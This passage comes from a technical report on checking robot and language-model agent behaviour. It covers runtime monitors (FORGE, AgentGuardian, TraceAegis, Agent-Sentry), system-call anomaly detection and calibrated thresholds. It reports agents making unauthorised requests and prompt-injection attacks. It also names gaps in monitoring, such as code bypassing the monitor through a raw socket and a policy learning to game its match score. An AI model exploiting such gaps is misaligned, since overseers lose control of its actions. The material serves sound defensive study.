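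In a simplified version for the delivery robot, let e be its distance in metres to one side of the planned line down a corridor. The controller steers back towards the line at 0.5e metres per second, while the uneven floor pushes the robot sideways at a speed w of up to 0.05 metres per second in either direction, so e changes at the rate −0.5e + w. Take V = e² and a funnel that extends 12 centimetres to each side. At e = 0.12, the controller contributes −0.06 and the floor at most +0.05, so the robot moves back towards the line. The same holds on the other side, so a robot that starts within 12 centimetres of the line stays within that distance. But if a worn wheel raises the sideways push to 0.08 metres per second, the robot can drift out of the funnel, and the proof no longer applies.

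Real robots have many more variables, so Majumdar and Tedrake use sums-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. At run time, a planner searches for a funnel that contains the current state and avoids the obstacles detected by the robot's sensors. Two manoeuvres can run in sequence if every possible end state of the first lies inside the entrance to the second's funnel. If the corridor manoeuvre can end 12 centimetres off the line but the lift manoeuvre must begin within 5 centimetres of it, the library needs an alignment manoeuvre between them. Majumdar and Tedrake tested their method on a small fixed-wing aeroplane flying among obstacles at about 12 miles per hour.

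The proof assumes that the mathematical model describes the robot well enough, that disturbances and sensing errors stay within their bounds, and that the verified controller is in use. The last assumption matters most for a learned policy. If the policy only chooses which verified manoeuvre to run, and the robot starts each manoeuvre inside its funnel, the guarantee for that manoeuvre holds, though the policy may choose a poor one. If a neural network commands the motors directly, the proof does not cover the network. A trace that stays inside the funnel then shows only that the network kept the robot there on that run.

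### A written permission for language-model agents

Entries for software agents can be simpler because the agents' actions already have names. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. People write its rules in Datalog, a logic language originally designed for querying databases, or have a language model translate them from plain English. FORGE blocks an action if any deny rule applies and lets it go ahead if only allow rules apply. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the operator's chosen default. If that default is refusal, the allow rules form an allowlist. Because deny rules take priority, a single deny rule about the lift threshold would also close the loophole in the robot's library.

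One of their test systems, MALADE, uses several language-model agents to judge whether a category of drugs has a link with a health outcome. The agents consult drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An allow rule permits a request to the FDA's data service if the following conditions hold:

- the request comes from the agent responsible for FDA queries;
- the user on whose behalf it is acting has the role "fda-access";
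- the agent has already obtained its supervisor's approval, through a registration tool, in the same session.

As a library entry, the rule permits one kind of action and sets three starting conditions. The permission ends with the session because the approval does not carry over. The rule does not limit the number of requests within a session.

Palumbo and colleagues ran the system on three medical questions, 15 times with FORGE and 15 times without it. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests without FORGE, at least one in every run, and none with it. Every answer was correct in both conditions. FORGE raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, because a blocked agent had to register and try again. The agents in these runs were skipping a required step and completed it when told to, so the results show that the rule works on careless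 agents but are weaker evidence about an agent under an attacker's control.

A separate test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. With only the benchmark's own defence, which repeats the user's request to the agent, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding FORGE with rules about where the details of each action came from cut successful attacks to 0.9%, but it also reduced ordinary task completion to 62.5%. With a stricter set of rules about information flow, task completion fell to 33.2%.

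FORGE guarantees that an action its rules forbid will not run, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about it. Either condition can fail. For example, an agent whose code writes directly to a network socket can bypass the monitor. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written. If a language model translates plain-English requirements into rules, it may leave out a clause or add one, so Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a rule and that no rule lacks a corresponding requirement.

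### When requirements are incomplete or too narrow

An obvious objection to this approach is that people cannot write the requirements well enough, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) largely supports this objection. It describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. One reason is that autonomous systems operate in uncertain environments, so nobody can list every situation in advance. Another is that people who write requirements for human operators leave many assumptions unstated, because operators can usually work out what was meant.

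The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects in its workspace while picking up a tool. Engineers without expertise in autonomy may write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is also an object. They may instead forbid contact only with listed objects, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Or they may reject each detailed requirement as untestable until only a high-level one remains, which is too vague to guide the designer.

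Dividing the task into two entries would solve part of this problem. The arm may touch nothing while approaching the tool, and the only contact allowed during the grasp is between the gripper and the tool. This removes the contradiction and replaces a list of objects to avoid with a single permitted contact. It is also consistent with the guidebook's general advice to specify what the system should achieve rather than how (unless the method is itself a requirement), use measurable goals where possible, look for conflicts between requirements, and write down the operating conditions they assume.

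Software agents add a difficulty because they often work out their plans only after receiving permission to act. Zhou and Zhang's assistant can process records locally or send them to an outside service. Permission to read the records does not include permission to disclose them to that service, and the user may not have known that disclosure would come up. A narrow permission then blocks a plan the user might have accepted, while a broad one allows disclosures nobody considered.

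*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how narrow rules affect an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. In its method, a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. An automated solver then searches for any case in which the draft would violate a stated security requirement, and people review the rules before use. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, these rules reduced successful attacks on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 0.7%, but also reduced its completion of ordinary tasks from 76.7% to 60.0%. When the researchers replaced them with rules developed for AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks. The solver's search for security violations could not have prevented this drop, because a set of rules that refused every action would pass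 it.

The reply to the objection is that a first licence can be narrow, as long as it is useful, and widened as evidence accumulates. Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone eventually meant for surveillance day and night in all weather. Its first licence might cover only daytime imaging in fair weather and light wind. If that is useful enough, the drone can enter service, and the records from its flights become evidence for a wider licence. The guidebook's version is task-based certification, which approves a system for particular tasks and adds more as the system matures.

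This approach works well when requirements are too narrow, and fairly well when they are incomplete, because anything the library does not yet address is refused by default. It helps much less when requirements are ambiguous or too broad. From the first day, however few tasks the licence covers, the contradiction about the robot arm is present and an entry that is too loose accepts bad behaviour. The guidebook also warns that restricting the operating conditions alone may not make the requirements adequate, because developers and testers still need a clear account of how people will use the system.

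Widening a licence also takes work, because the owners need evidence for each combination of conditions they add. Ten conditions that can each be easy or hard give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the drone example shows that approving two difficulties separately does not cover them together. The owners can leave most combinations unapproved. Changing the requirements can be worse, as Tate and colleagues warn that this may undermine the arguments behind existing approvals. Each entry should therefore record the requirement it came from. If the building's passengers decide that ten seconds in the doorway is too long, the owners can then find and retest every entry that relies on that figure.

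## Learning a library from recorded behaviour

Owners who can't write down everything they want can record the system at work, keep the runs that people judge acceptable, and build the library from those. The library can then include behaviours that nobody thought of in advance. But recordings contain only what the system did, and later runs will rarely repeat it exactly, so the owners also need a way to generalise from the recordings.

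### Short sequences of system calls

The early model for this approach comes from computer security. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built libraries of normal behaviour for Unix programs that run with full administrative rights, because an intruder who takes over such a program can control the whole machine. They recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, read it and so on. Each trace listed these calls in order, without their arguments or timing. Complete traces seldom repeat, but the order of calls within a short stretch was very consistent, so the libraries stored only which call follows which within a few steps.

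The same method works on any sequence of named events, including the delivery robot's. Suppose the owners record one good run:

load, call, enter, ride, exit, deliver, call, enter, ride, exit

The robot loads a parcel, calls the lift, rides up, delivers the parcel and rides back. The method slides a window of three events along this run, one event at a time. For the first event in each window, it records the events that come one and two steps later.

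| Event | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| load | call | enter |
| call | enter | ride |
| enter | ride | exit |
| ride | exit | deliver |
| exit | deliver | call |
| deliver | call | enter |

The run contains 17 pairs of events, nine of them one step apart and eight two steps apart. Five are repeats, so the library has 12 entries. To check a new run, the method slides the same window along it and counts the pairs that are missing from the library. Suppose that on the way back the robot halts on the lift threshold before entering:

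load, call, enter, ride, exit, deliver, call, halt, enter, ride

Five of this run's 17 pairs are missing, or 29%. One unusual event produces several mismatches because it disturbs every window it falls in.

The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the sequence does not include durations. If the owners add a good run in which the robot halts for two seconds while somebody steps out of the lift, those five pairs enter the library, and a four-minute halt in the doorway then matches perfectly. Second, the library accepts runs that nobody recorded. If the robot finishes the first run by delivering again, every pair is already in the library, although the robot has delivered twice after loading once. It may have been carrying two parcels, or it may have delivered nothing the second time, and a window of three events is too short to show which.

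For sendmail, a program that sends and receives email, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages that varied in features such as length, content and destination. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six, only about 1,500 distinct pairs. For the printing program lpr, the number of distinct pairs was 534. In a sample of 10,000 sendmail calls, almost all the new pairs appeared in the first 3,000.

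They then compared other traces with these libraries. The figures below are for a window of six.

| Trace | Mismatches | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Other programs, such as a web server, compared with sendmail | 27 to 1,984 | 5% to 32% |
| Attack that makes sendmail append a message to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows sendmail's memory through the system log (four runs) | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
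| Attack through an old "decode" mail address | 24 | 0.3% |
| Attack that makes lpr overwrite a file | 12 | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Harmless error in which messages circulate between two accounts | 58 | 1.8% |

Normal sendmail runs had no mismatches only because Forrest and colleagues had kept adding mismatched pairs to the library while they built it, so the 1996 results don't measure false alarms. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) measured them by recording everyday use of lpr on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for two weeks. They stored exact sequences of ten calls instead of pairs. A library built from 700 print jobs raised about one false alarm per 100 further jobs, or two a day, and one built from 1,400 jobs raised about half as many. They had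 set the alarm threshold to catch the one attack on lpr they knew of, so the results give little idea of how many other attacks the library would miss.

Some attacks leave the order of calls unchanged. For example, an intruder may steal a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it, while the program runs normally. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss such attacks, as well as intruders who log in with somebody else's password.

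They also argued that traces should be regular because most programs' code does not change and makes its system calls at fixed places. This reasoning does not apply to a neural network, so the owners of a learned policy have to measure how regular its behaviour is.

### Learning permissions for an agent's tools

The idea has returned for language-model agents, with tool calls in place of system calls. An agent can use the same email tool to send a report to a colleague or a password file to a stranger, so a learned library has to generalise over each tool's inputs as well as the order of calls.

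Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, record an agent during a staging phase, in which users give it only valid tasks. The log contains the language model's prompts, written reasoning and outputs, including its tool calls. AgentGuardian turns this log into a set of permissions for each tool:

1. It draws a graph of the tools, with a link from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run.
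2. It converts each call into a list of 150 numbers that represents the reasoning, the tool, its input and its result, along with measurements such as the time of day and the length of the text.
3. It groups similar calls into clusters.
4. For each cluster, it works out the permitted range of every measurement and a text pattern that covers the recorded inputs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges the draft patterns into a shorter set.
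5. In operation, it permits a call only if the graph allows the call at that point and the call fits at least one cluster.

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two agents, a research assistant that summarises a topic and emails the result, and an agent that diagnoses computer faults. For each agent, they used 60 valid tasks for staging, then tested on 40 more valid tasks and 10 misleading or malicious ones. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 bad tasks and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 valid ones. Half of the wrongly rejected tasks had inputs or running times more than twice as long as the learned limits, and the rest used sequences of tools that had not come up in staging. AgentGuardian also flagged six valid tasks in which the language model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues count these six separately, but a user would have seen 14 of the 80 valid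 tasks flagged.

Twenty bad tasks are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With two misses, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 32%. Some of the tasks were also easy to catch: the published examples for the research assistant include malformed email addresses. Both misses were on the fault-finding agent, whose published examples hide a command in an ordinary complaint about a slow computer. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns cannot reliably separate harmless instructions from malicious ones in free text.

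From 10 recorded tasks, AgentGuardian learned a pattern for the file-writing tool that accepted practically any text, while the pattern it learned from 60 tasks was much stricter. In a library of system-call pairs, by contrast, more recordings can only add entries, so a small library tends to cause false alarms. A method that generalises as freely as AgentGuardian can instead miss deviations when it learns from a small sample.

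*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses less information. It reads the log of a gateway between the agent and its tools, which records each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of its test agents directs patients to the right department of a clinic. The agent looks up the patient's symptoms, asks for recommended departments, and then fetches a checklist from each one.

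TraceAegis first assigns each tool a level by where it appears in normal runs. If some runs consult orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, the two departments' tools share a level. The system then splits every run into units with one tool from each level, so a visit to both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. The clinic agent has 18 departments, so there are 306 ordered pairs of departments but only 18 units to learn.

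Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and merges the rules for units that use the same tools. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule covers both complaints. For each new run, TraceAegis first checks that every unit has occurred before, then uses the language model to check whether the details fit the rule.

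Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs were malicious and followed an unfamiliar sequence of tools. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. The table compares how some of the language models performed alone and inside TraceAegis.

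| Agent and language model | Unfamiliar sequences caught, of 150 (alone → TraceAegis) | Wrong content caught, of 150 (alone → TraceAegis) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 120 → 141 | 113 → 148 |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 134 → 150 | 13 → 130 |
| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B-IT | 64 → 150 | 40 → 64 |

The check on sequences worked well with all three models, but the check on content depended heavily on which model did the judging. The published scores imply that the tests used about 300 normal runs per agent, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of them in the first row of the table and 18 in the second. At those rates (3% and 6%), TraceAegis would raise 30 to 60 false alarms a day for an agent that handled 1,000 normal requests a day.

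Splitting the runs into units mattered more than the rules about content. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On the clinic tests with DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 0.965 to 0.908 without the content rules and to 0.756 without the splitting. In one example, a rule learned from unsplit runs mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and left oncology out of one of its conditions.

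In a separate test at a technology company, a security team tampered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, including some in which the agent wrote its report before running the final verification. Liu and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for this test.

### Estimating what the recordings missed

A library learned from recordings is bound to be incomplete, but the recordings themselves give an idea of how incomplete. Suppose the owners record n runs of the robot and assign each to a behaviour type, for example by its sequence of events. Let f₁ be the number of types that appear in exactly one run. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new type is

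U = f₁ / n.

If 60 types each appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, U = 60/1,000, so about 6% of further runs should show a new type. This is because 60 of the 1,000 runs, or 6%, have a type that appears in none of the other 999. The next run should be about as likely to show a type not seen before.

*STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared so far, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would count as a new type. For the robot, this is true only if the description map puts unacceptable behaviour, such as parking in the doorway, in a type of its own.

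The 6% is a share of runs, and the number of missing types may be large. The related Chao1 estimator puts the number of unseen types at roughly f₁²/(2f₂) or more, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 30, that gives 3,600/60 = 60 unseen types, which together make up the 6% and so average one run in 1,000 each. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses this estimator to judge how well a log represents the process behind it. It also warns that a small sample may contain no type seen only once, which makes the log look complete. For example, six runs that show three types twice each would give U = 0, and the owners should then record more runs.

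All of this assumes that later runs happen under the same conditions as the recorded ones. Hofmeyr and colleagues also recorded the same version of lpr on a computer at the University of New Mexico. Only 29% of the six-call sequences in the MIT library also appeared in the New Mexico library. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, welcome this variety because an attack that looks normal at one site may stand out at another. But the variety also means that an estimate of 6% for one building may be far too low for the building next door.

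### Observed behaviour and approved behaviour

The Good-Turing estimate helps estimate how much behaviour is missing from the recordings, but it cannot show whether the recorded behaviour is acceptable. A behaviour is *observed* if it appears in a recording, but *approved* only if someone responsible has judged it acceptable under stated conditions.

Suppose the owners let the trained robot work for a month and make a library from everything it does. Parking in the lift doorway happens every day, so it becomes one of the best-supported entries. An emergency stop that the robot needs once in 5,000 runs has about an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000. If it does appear, a filter for rare behaviour may remove it. AgentGuardian can discard recorded inputs that fall below a minimum frequency, and TraceAegis instructs its language model to keep the conditions found in most examples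 and remove outliers. Such filters protect the library from an occasional bad run, but here they would keep the doorway parking and delete the emergency stop.

Abaev and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the agents' language model, GPT-4.1, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The number of valid tasks on which the model went wrong rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for the fault-finding agent. With smaller models, planning errors also got into the recordings and made the learned permissions worse. Even permissions learned from a clean recording can include accidental restrictions. One set lets an agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25 because those were the earliest and latest times in the log.

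In intrusion detection, leaving rare behaviour out of the library can be right. Hofmeyr and colleagues separate normal behaviour from legal behaviour, which includes everything the program's code permits, and they want the library to contain only normal behaviour. A program that runs out of disk space is acting legally, but its administrator would like to know. When they looked into their false alarms, they found this kind of problem, including a print job too large for the disk that held the log. The alarm took someone a few minutes to look into and may have been useful. If the check can stop a robot, though, leaving out a rare but necessary action could be dangerous.

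Human review is the most direct remedy for bad habits. Reviewers can watch runs before they enter the library, or read the entries afterwards. Few people could judge 1,500 pairs of system calls. AgentGuardian's text patterns are meant to be readable, but they can also mislead. According to its caption, one published pattern limits an agent to text files in two folders. As printed, the pattern ends with an alternative that matches any string without spaces, so it would accept text files in almost any folder. A reviewer would be more likely to notice this by testing the pattern on files it should refuse than by reading it.

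Those files would be negative examples, or cases people have labelled unacceptable. Both reviewers and learners can use them. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) extended the work of Forrest and colleagues by training on both normal and attacked runs of sendmail, and its methods separated all the attacked runs in a test set from the normal ones. Negative examples are most useful where good and bad behaviour look alike. If the owners label two-second halts on the threshold as good and four-minute halts as bad, a learner given the durations can place the limit between them. But the labels, like a blocklist, cover only the faults people already know about.

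Neither remedy supplies good behaviour that the recordings lack. The owners can record more of it by staging rare cases, as Forrest and colleagues did when they sent messages that bounced or needed forwarding. For example, the owners might sound the fire alarm during a lift ride, block the way out of the lift, or have a person step in front of the robot. Staging finds only the gaps that somebody thinks of. The owners should leave staged runs out of the Good-Turing calculation, because they show rare types far more often than ordinary use would.

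The policy may also respond badly to a staged case, so someone has to judge each response before it becomes an entry. For an emergency stop, it is safer to write the entry from the requirement, with a maximum stopping distance and a rule for when the robot may move again. The staged runs can then test whether the robot meets both.

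## Deciding whether a behaviour matches

Once the owners have a library, they have to choose a rule for deciding whether a described run x = d(τ) matches it. The rules below go roughly from strict to loose.

### Exact membership and automata

The strictest rule accepts x only if x ∈ L, where L is the set of approved descriptions. A program can look x up in a table, and every acceptance can be traced to something a person approved. This works for small sets of descriptions, such as the 40 combinations of zone, movement, doors and people described earlier, but not for whole runs, which rarely repeat exactly.

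An automaton can accept a sequence that nobody listed, as long as each step follows a permitted transition. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build one from recorded runs of language-model agents:

1. Put all the recorded sequences into a prefix tree, where every distinct beginning of a sequence is a state.
2. Merge all the states that follow the same event. An agent with 20 kinds of event then has 21 states, one per event plus a starting state.
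3. Drop any transition that occurred only once in the recordings, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The prefix tree accepts only beginnings of recorded runs, so it is still an exact membership test. Merging loosens the rule. Cho and colleagues score a new run by its replay fitness, k/T, where T is the number of events in the run and k is the number the automaton can follow.

Take the delivery robot's approved run from the previous section, in which it loads a parcel, delivers it and rides back. Merging gives seven states. In a new run, the robot halts on the lift threshold on the way back:

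load, call, enter, ride, exit, deliver, call, halt, enter, ride, exit

This run fails the exact membership test because the automaton follows the first seven events but has no transition from "call" to "halt". If replay stops there, the fitness is 7/11, or 0.64. Like the library of pairs in the previous section, the automaton also accepts a run with two deliveries after one load, because it stores only which events may directly follow each event.

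Across twelve public datasets, the automata of Cho and colleagues had only 7 to 43 states and could follow almost every event in runs held back from training. Where tested, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. But a bad run is rarely a random shuffle, and the recordings included both failed and successful runs, so these automata describe usual behaviour rather than acceptable behaviour. In one test, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models had a fitness of 1.000 on each model. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of events more than the model does. If so, an agent's owners could replace its language model and see no change in the match.

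People can also write the automaton themselves, to contain the behaviours they approve. *Soteria* (2026) blocks any tool call that is not on the list for the agent's current state. In one example, an agent handling a reservation tries to skip a required check. The monitor blocks the call and returns a list of available actions, and the agent then corrects itself.

### Alignment cost

Process mining, which studies business processes through their event logs, has a more forgiving rule. Its practitioners compare a log with a model of the intended process, which they call conformance checking. The standard technique is alignment, which Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, describe as moving through the trace and the model side by side. There are three kinds of move:

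- a synchronous move, where both take the same step;
- a log move, where the trace contains an event that the model does not have at that point;
- a model move, where the model requires an event that the trace lacks.

Synchronous moves are normally free, and each other move m has a cost δ(m). A trace can have many alignments with the same model, so the score is the cost of the cheapest one:

C(τ) = min over alignments γ of Σ δ(m), summed over the moves m in γ.

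*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) converts this cost, C, into a fitness value, 1 − C/C_worst, where C_worst is the worst-case cost.

Suppose every log move and model move adds 1 to C. The run with the halt aligns with the approved run through ten synchronous moves and one log move, so C = 1. In the worst case, none of the 11 events in the new run or the 10 in the approved run would match, so C_worst = 21 and the fitness is 1 − 1/21, about 0.95. Replay gave the same run 0.64 because it stopped at the unexpected event, whereas alignment skips that event and continues.

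If the robot rides up and back but never delivers the parcel, the alignment needs one model move, for the missing delivery, so its cost is also 1 and its fitness is again 0.95. With equal costs, a brief halt and a failed delivery count as equally serious. Schwanen and van der Aalst point out that costs can depend on the activity and on its place in the process, so the owners could set 1 for a halt and 20 for a missing delivery. Whoever approves the library should also approve these costs, because they determine which behaviours pass.

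Aligning a trace with one approved run is quick, but aligning it with a model that permits many runs can be very slow. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the second problem is PSPACE-complete for safe Petri nets, a common notation for processes with parallel steps, so no known method is fast in the worst case. They also show that a fast method exists for models that work like ordinary state machines, with only one step active at a time. This is a reason to keep a library's entries sequential where possible.

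*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) trains a model by using alignment to compare its reasoning with a reference. Once a policy has been trained on its match score, a good match is weaker evidence that it behaves well, because the policy may have learned to raise the score without behaving well, as it can with any reward.

### Distances, classifiers and judges

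Automata and alignments ignore duration unless the events record it. A distance rule works with measurements. It describes each run by a list of numbers and finds the nearest approved run b:

s(x) = min over b in L of √( Σⱼ ((xⱼ − bⱼ)/wⱼ)² ).

The run passes if s(x) is at most a limit t. The weight wⱼ sets how large a difference in measurement j counts as one unit. Suppose the nearest approved lift ride has 2 seconds on the threshold and 60 seconds inside, and the weights are 2 and 30 seconds. A ride with 4 seconds on the threshold and 90 seconds inside is 1.4 units away, and a ride with 240 seconds on the threshold and 60 seconds inside is 119 units away. If the weight for time on the threshold were 200 seconds, the 240-second halt would be only 1.2 units away. Choosing the weights therefore matters as much as choosing t.

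A learned classifier can find a boundary from examples. It estimates the probability p(x) that a behaviour is unacceptable, and the checker accepts the behaviour if p(x) is below a chosen limit. This usually requires examples of bad behaviour, and the estimate may be poor for faults unlike those examples. A one-class classifier trains on good examples alone and scores how unusual a new one is. The automata of Cho and colleagues can provide such a score, the average surprise of each event:

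−(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ),

where P(aₜ | qₜ) estimates from the recordings how often event aₜ follows state qₜ. If the robot halts after 2% of its lift calls, a halt adds 5.6 bits of surprise before averaging, while an event that happens 98% of the time adds only 0.03. This lets the checker rank runs that the automaton accepts equally. However, it also penalises rare but necessary actions such as an emergency stop.

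The loosest rule is to give a language model the library entry, a description of the behaviour and perhaps the user's request, and ask whether the behaviour matches the entry. This judge can assess content that would be hard to express as a formula, but its answer depends on its prompt and on which model is used, as the TraceAegis results in the previous section showed. *AgentLTL* (2026) notes that reviewer models also make errors that vary between attempts, and instead checks the trace against a formula in temporal logic. In one of its examples, an agent skips the retrieval calls but gives the same answer, so a judge reading only the answer would miss the skipped calls.

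### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Distances, alignment costs and classifier scores all need a cut-off. Conformal calibration chooses one from approved runs, with a target for the share of good runs that the checker will flag:

1. Fix the description map, the library and the score.
2. Collect n approved runs that played no part in building the library or training the score, and score each one.
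3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm target of α, take the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag any new run that scores above the threshold.

With 199 approved runs and a 5% target, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If a new good run comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, whatever the distribution of the scores (leaving ties aside). It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

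The runs in step 2 have to be separate from those in the library because a library run is at distance zero from itself. If the owners calibrated on library runs, the threshold would be zero and almost every new run would fail.

Adding 1 to n matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the 95th percentile without the correction is the 19th smallest score, and a new good run scores above it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected formula uses the largest score, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from distances or prediction errors, omits the correction and therefore treats its stated rate as approximate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs per task, the fewest that allow a 5% target. The threshold is then the largest of the 19 scores,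 so a single unusual run can determine it.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a p-value. If higher scores are more suspicious, then

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

and the checker flags a run when p ≤ α. They also show that the false-alarm guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the owners might have collected. A particular set may be unlucky. With 199 runs and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate lies between about 2% and 8% for roughly 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues give a stricter method that lets the owners limit the chance of getting an unlucky set, though it may catch fewer bad runs.

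A robot produces a score at every moment, and the scores within a run are related, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs. A simple method is to represent each run by its highest score, so that the 5% applies to the chance of any false alarm during a run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this method conservative. If the robot's scores are normally higher at the lift than in a corridor, a single threshold must be high enough for the lift and may miss trouble in the corridor. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that changes during the run.

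Calibrating on good runs limits false alarms but not missed deviations. A score made of random numbers would meet the 5% target and still miss about 95% of bad runs. If the owners have recorded failures, they can calibrate on those to limit missed deviations instead. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets its threshold on robot actions that caused a spill, which bounds the chance of accepting another action that causes one. The bound applies only to spills that come from the same source as the recorded ones.

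### How retraining and new environments break the guarantee

The argument about 200 equally likely places requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a set of scores does not depend on their order. The new run could then just as well have been one of the 199. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several things that tend to break exchangeability in deployment, including changes in the environment or the operator's behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

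Retraining the policy can also make the threshold unreliable. Suppose a new version of the delivery robot takes corners slightly wider, which is harmless but puts every run further from the library. If 60 of every 200 good runs now score above the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is 30%. Moving the original policy to a building with a slower lift could have the same effect. A change can also lower the scores of good and bad runs alike, which is harder to notice because the checker raises fewer alarms.

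The owners can collect new calibration runs after each change, but someone must judge those runs acceptable before the owners calibrate on them. If the new version has started parking in the lift doorway, calibrating on unreviewed runs would raise the threshold enough for the parking to pass.

### Agent-Sentry, a matcher with three layers

A checker can combine several rules so that the quicker ones settle most cases. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a monitor that protects language-model agents from prompt injection, the attacks using hidden instructions that AgentDojo simulates. Before the agent takes an action that has an outside effect, such as making a payment or sending an email, the monitor examines it.

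Agent-Sentry's provenance graph records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, from a trusted source such as a contacts list, or from an untrusted one such as an incoming email. The agent reports these sources itself. The monitor checks some of the reports against the source text, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the graph still depends on the agent.

**Layer 1** checks the structure of the graph. One version uses XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, to estimate the probability that a proposed call is malicious. It uses 17 features of the call, including its position in the run, the fraction of its values that came from untrusted sources, the number of sensitive values such as account numbers, and whether any value appears word for word in untrusted text. The monitor allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it if the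 probability is 0.66 or higher, and otherwise passes it to the next layer. The other version uses 11 hand-written detectors. A search through labelled runs finds combinations of their results that occur only in harmless calls, only in malicious ones, or in both.

**Layer 2** is an allowlist of tool, argument and value triplets taken from harmless runs, such as the email tool, its recipient field and a colleague's address. It covers 16 kinds of argument whose values change slowly, and leaves out free text and web addresses. It allows a call if the values it can check are on the list and come from trusted sources, and sends all other calls to the judge.

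**Layer 3** is a language model, Qwen 3.5-35B. Its input is the user's request, the proposed call, the sources of the call's values, a few earlier calls and short excerpts of any untrusted text involved. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number the agent has never used. The first two layers can't resolve this case, but Layer 3 can check that the user asked for the payment.

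Provenance helps when a value is acceptable in one task and suspicious in another. In the tests, the same email address was the intended recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A list of permitted addresses would have to accept or refuse it in both. On Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark, Progent, a rival system that uses written rules, blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

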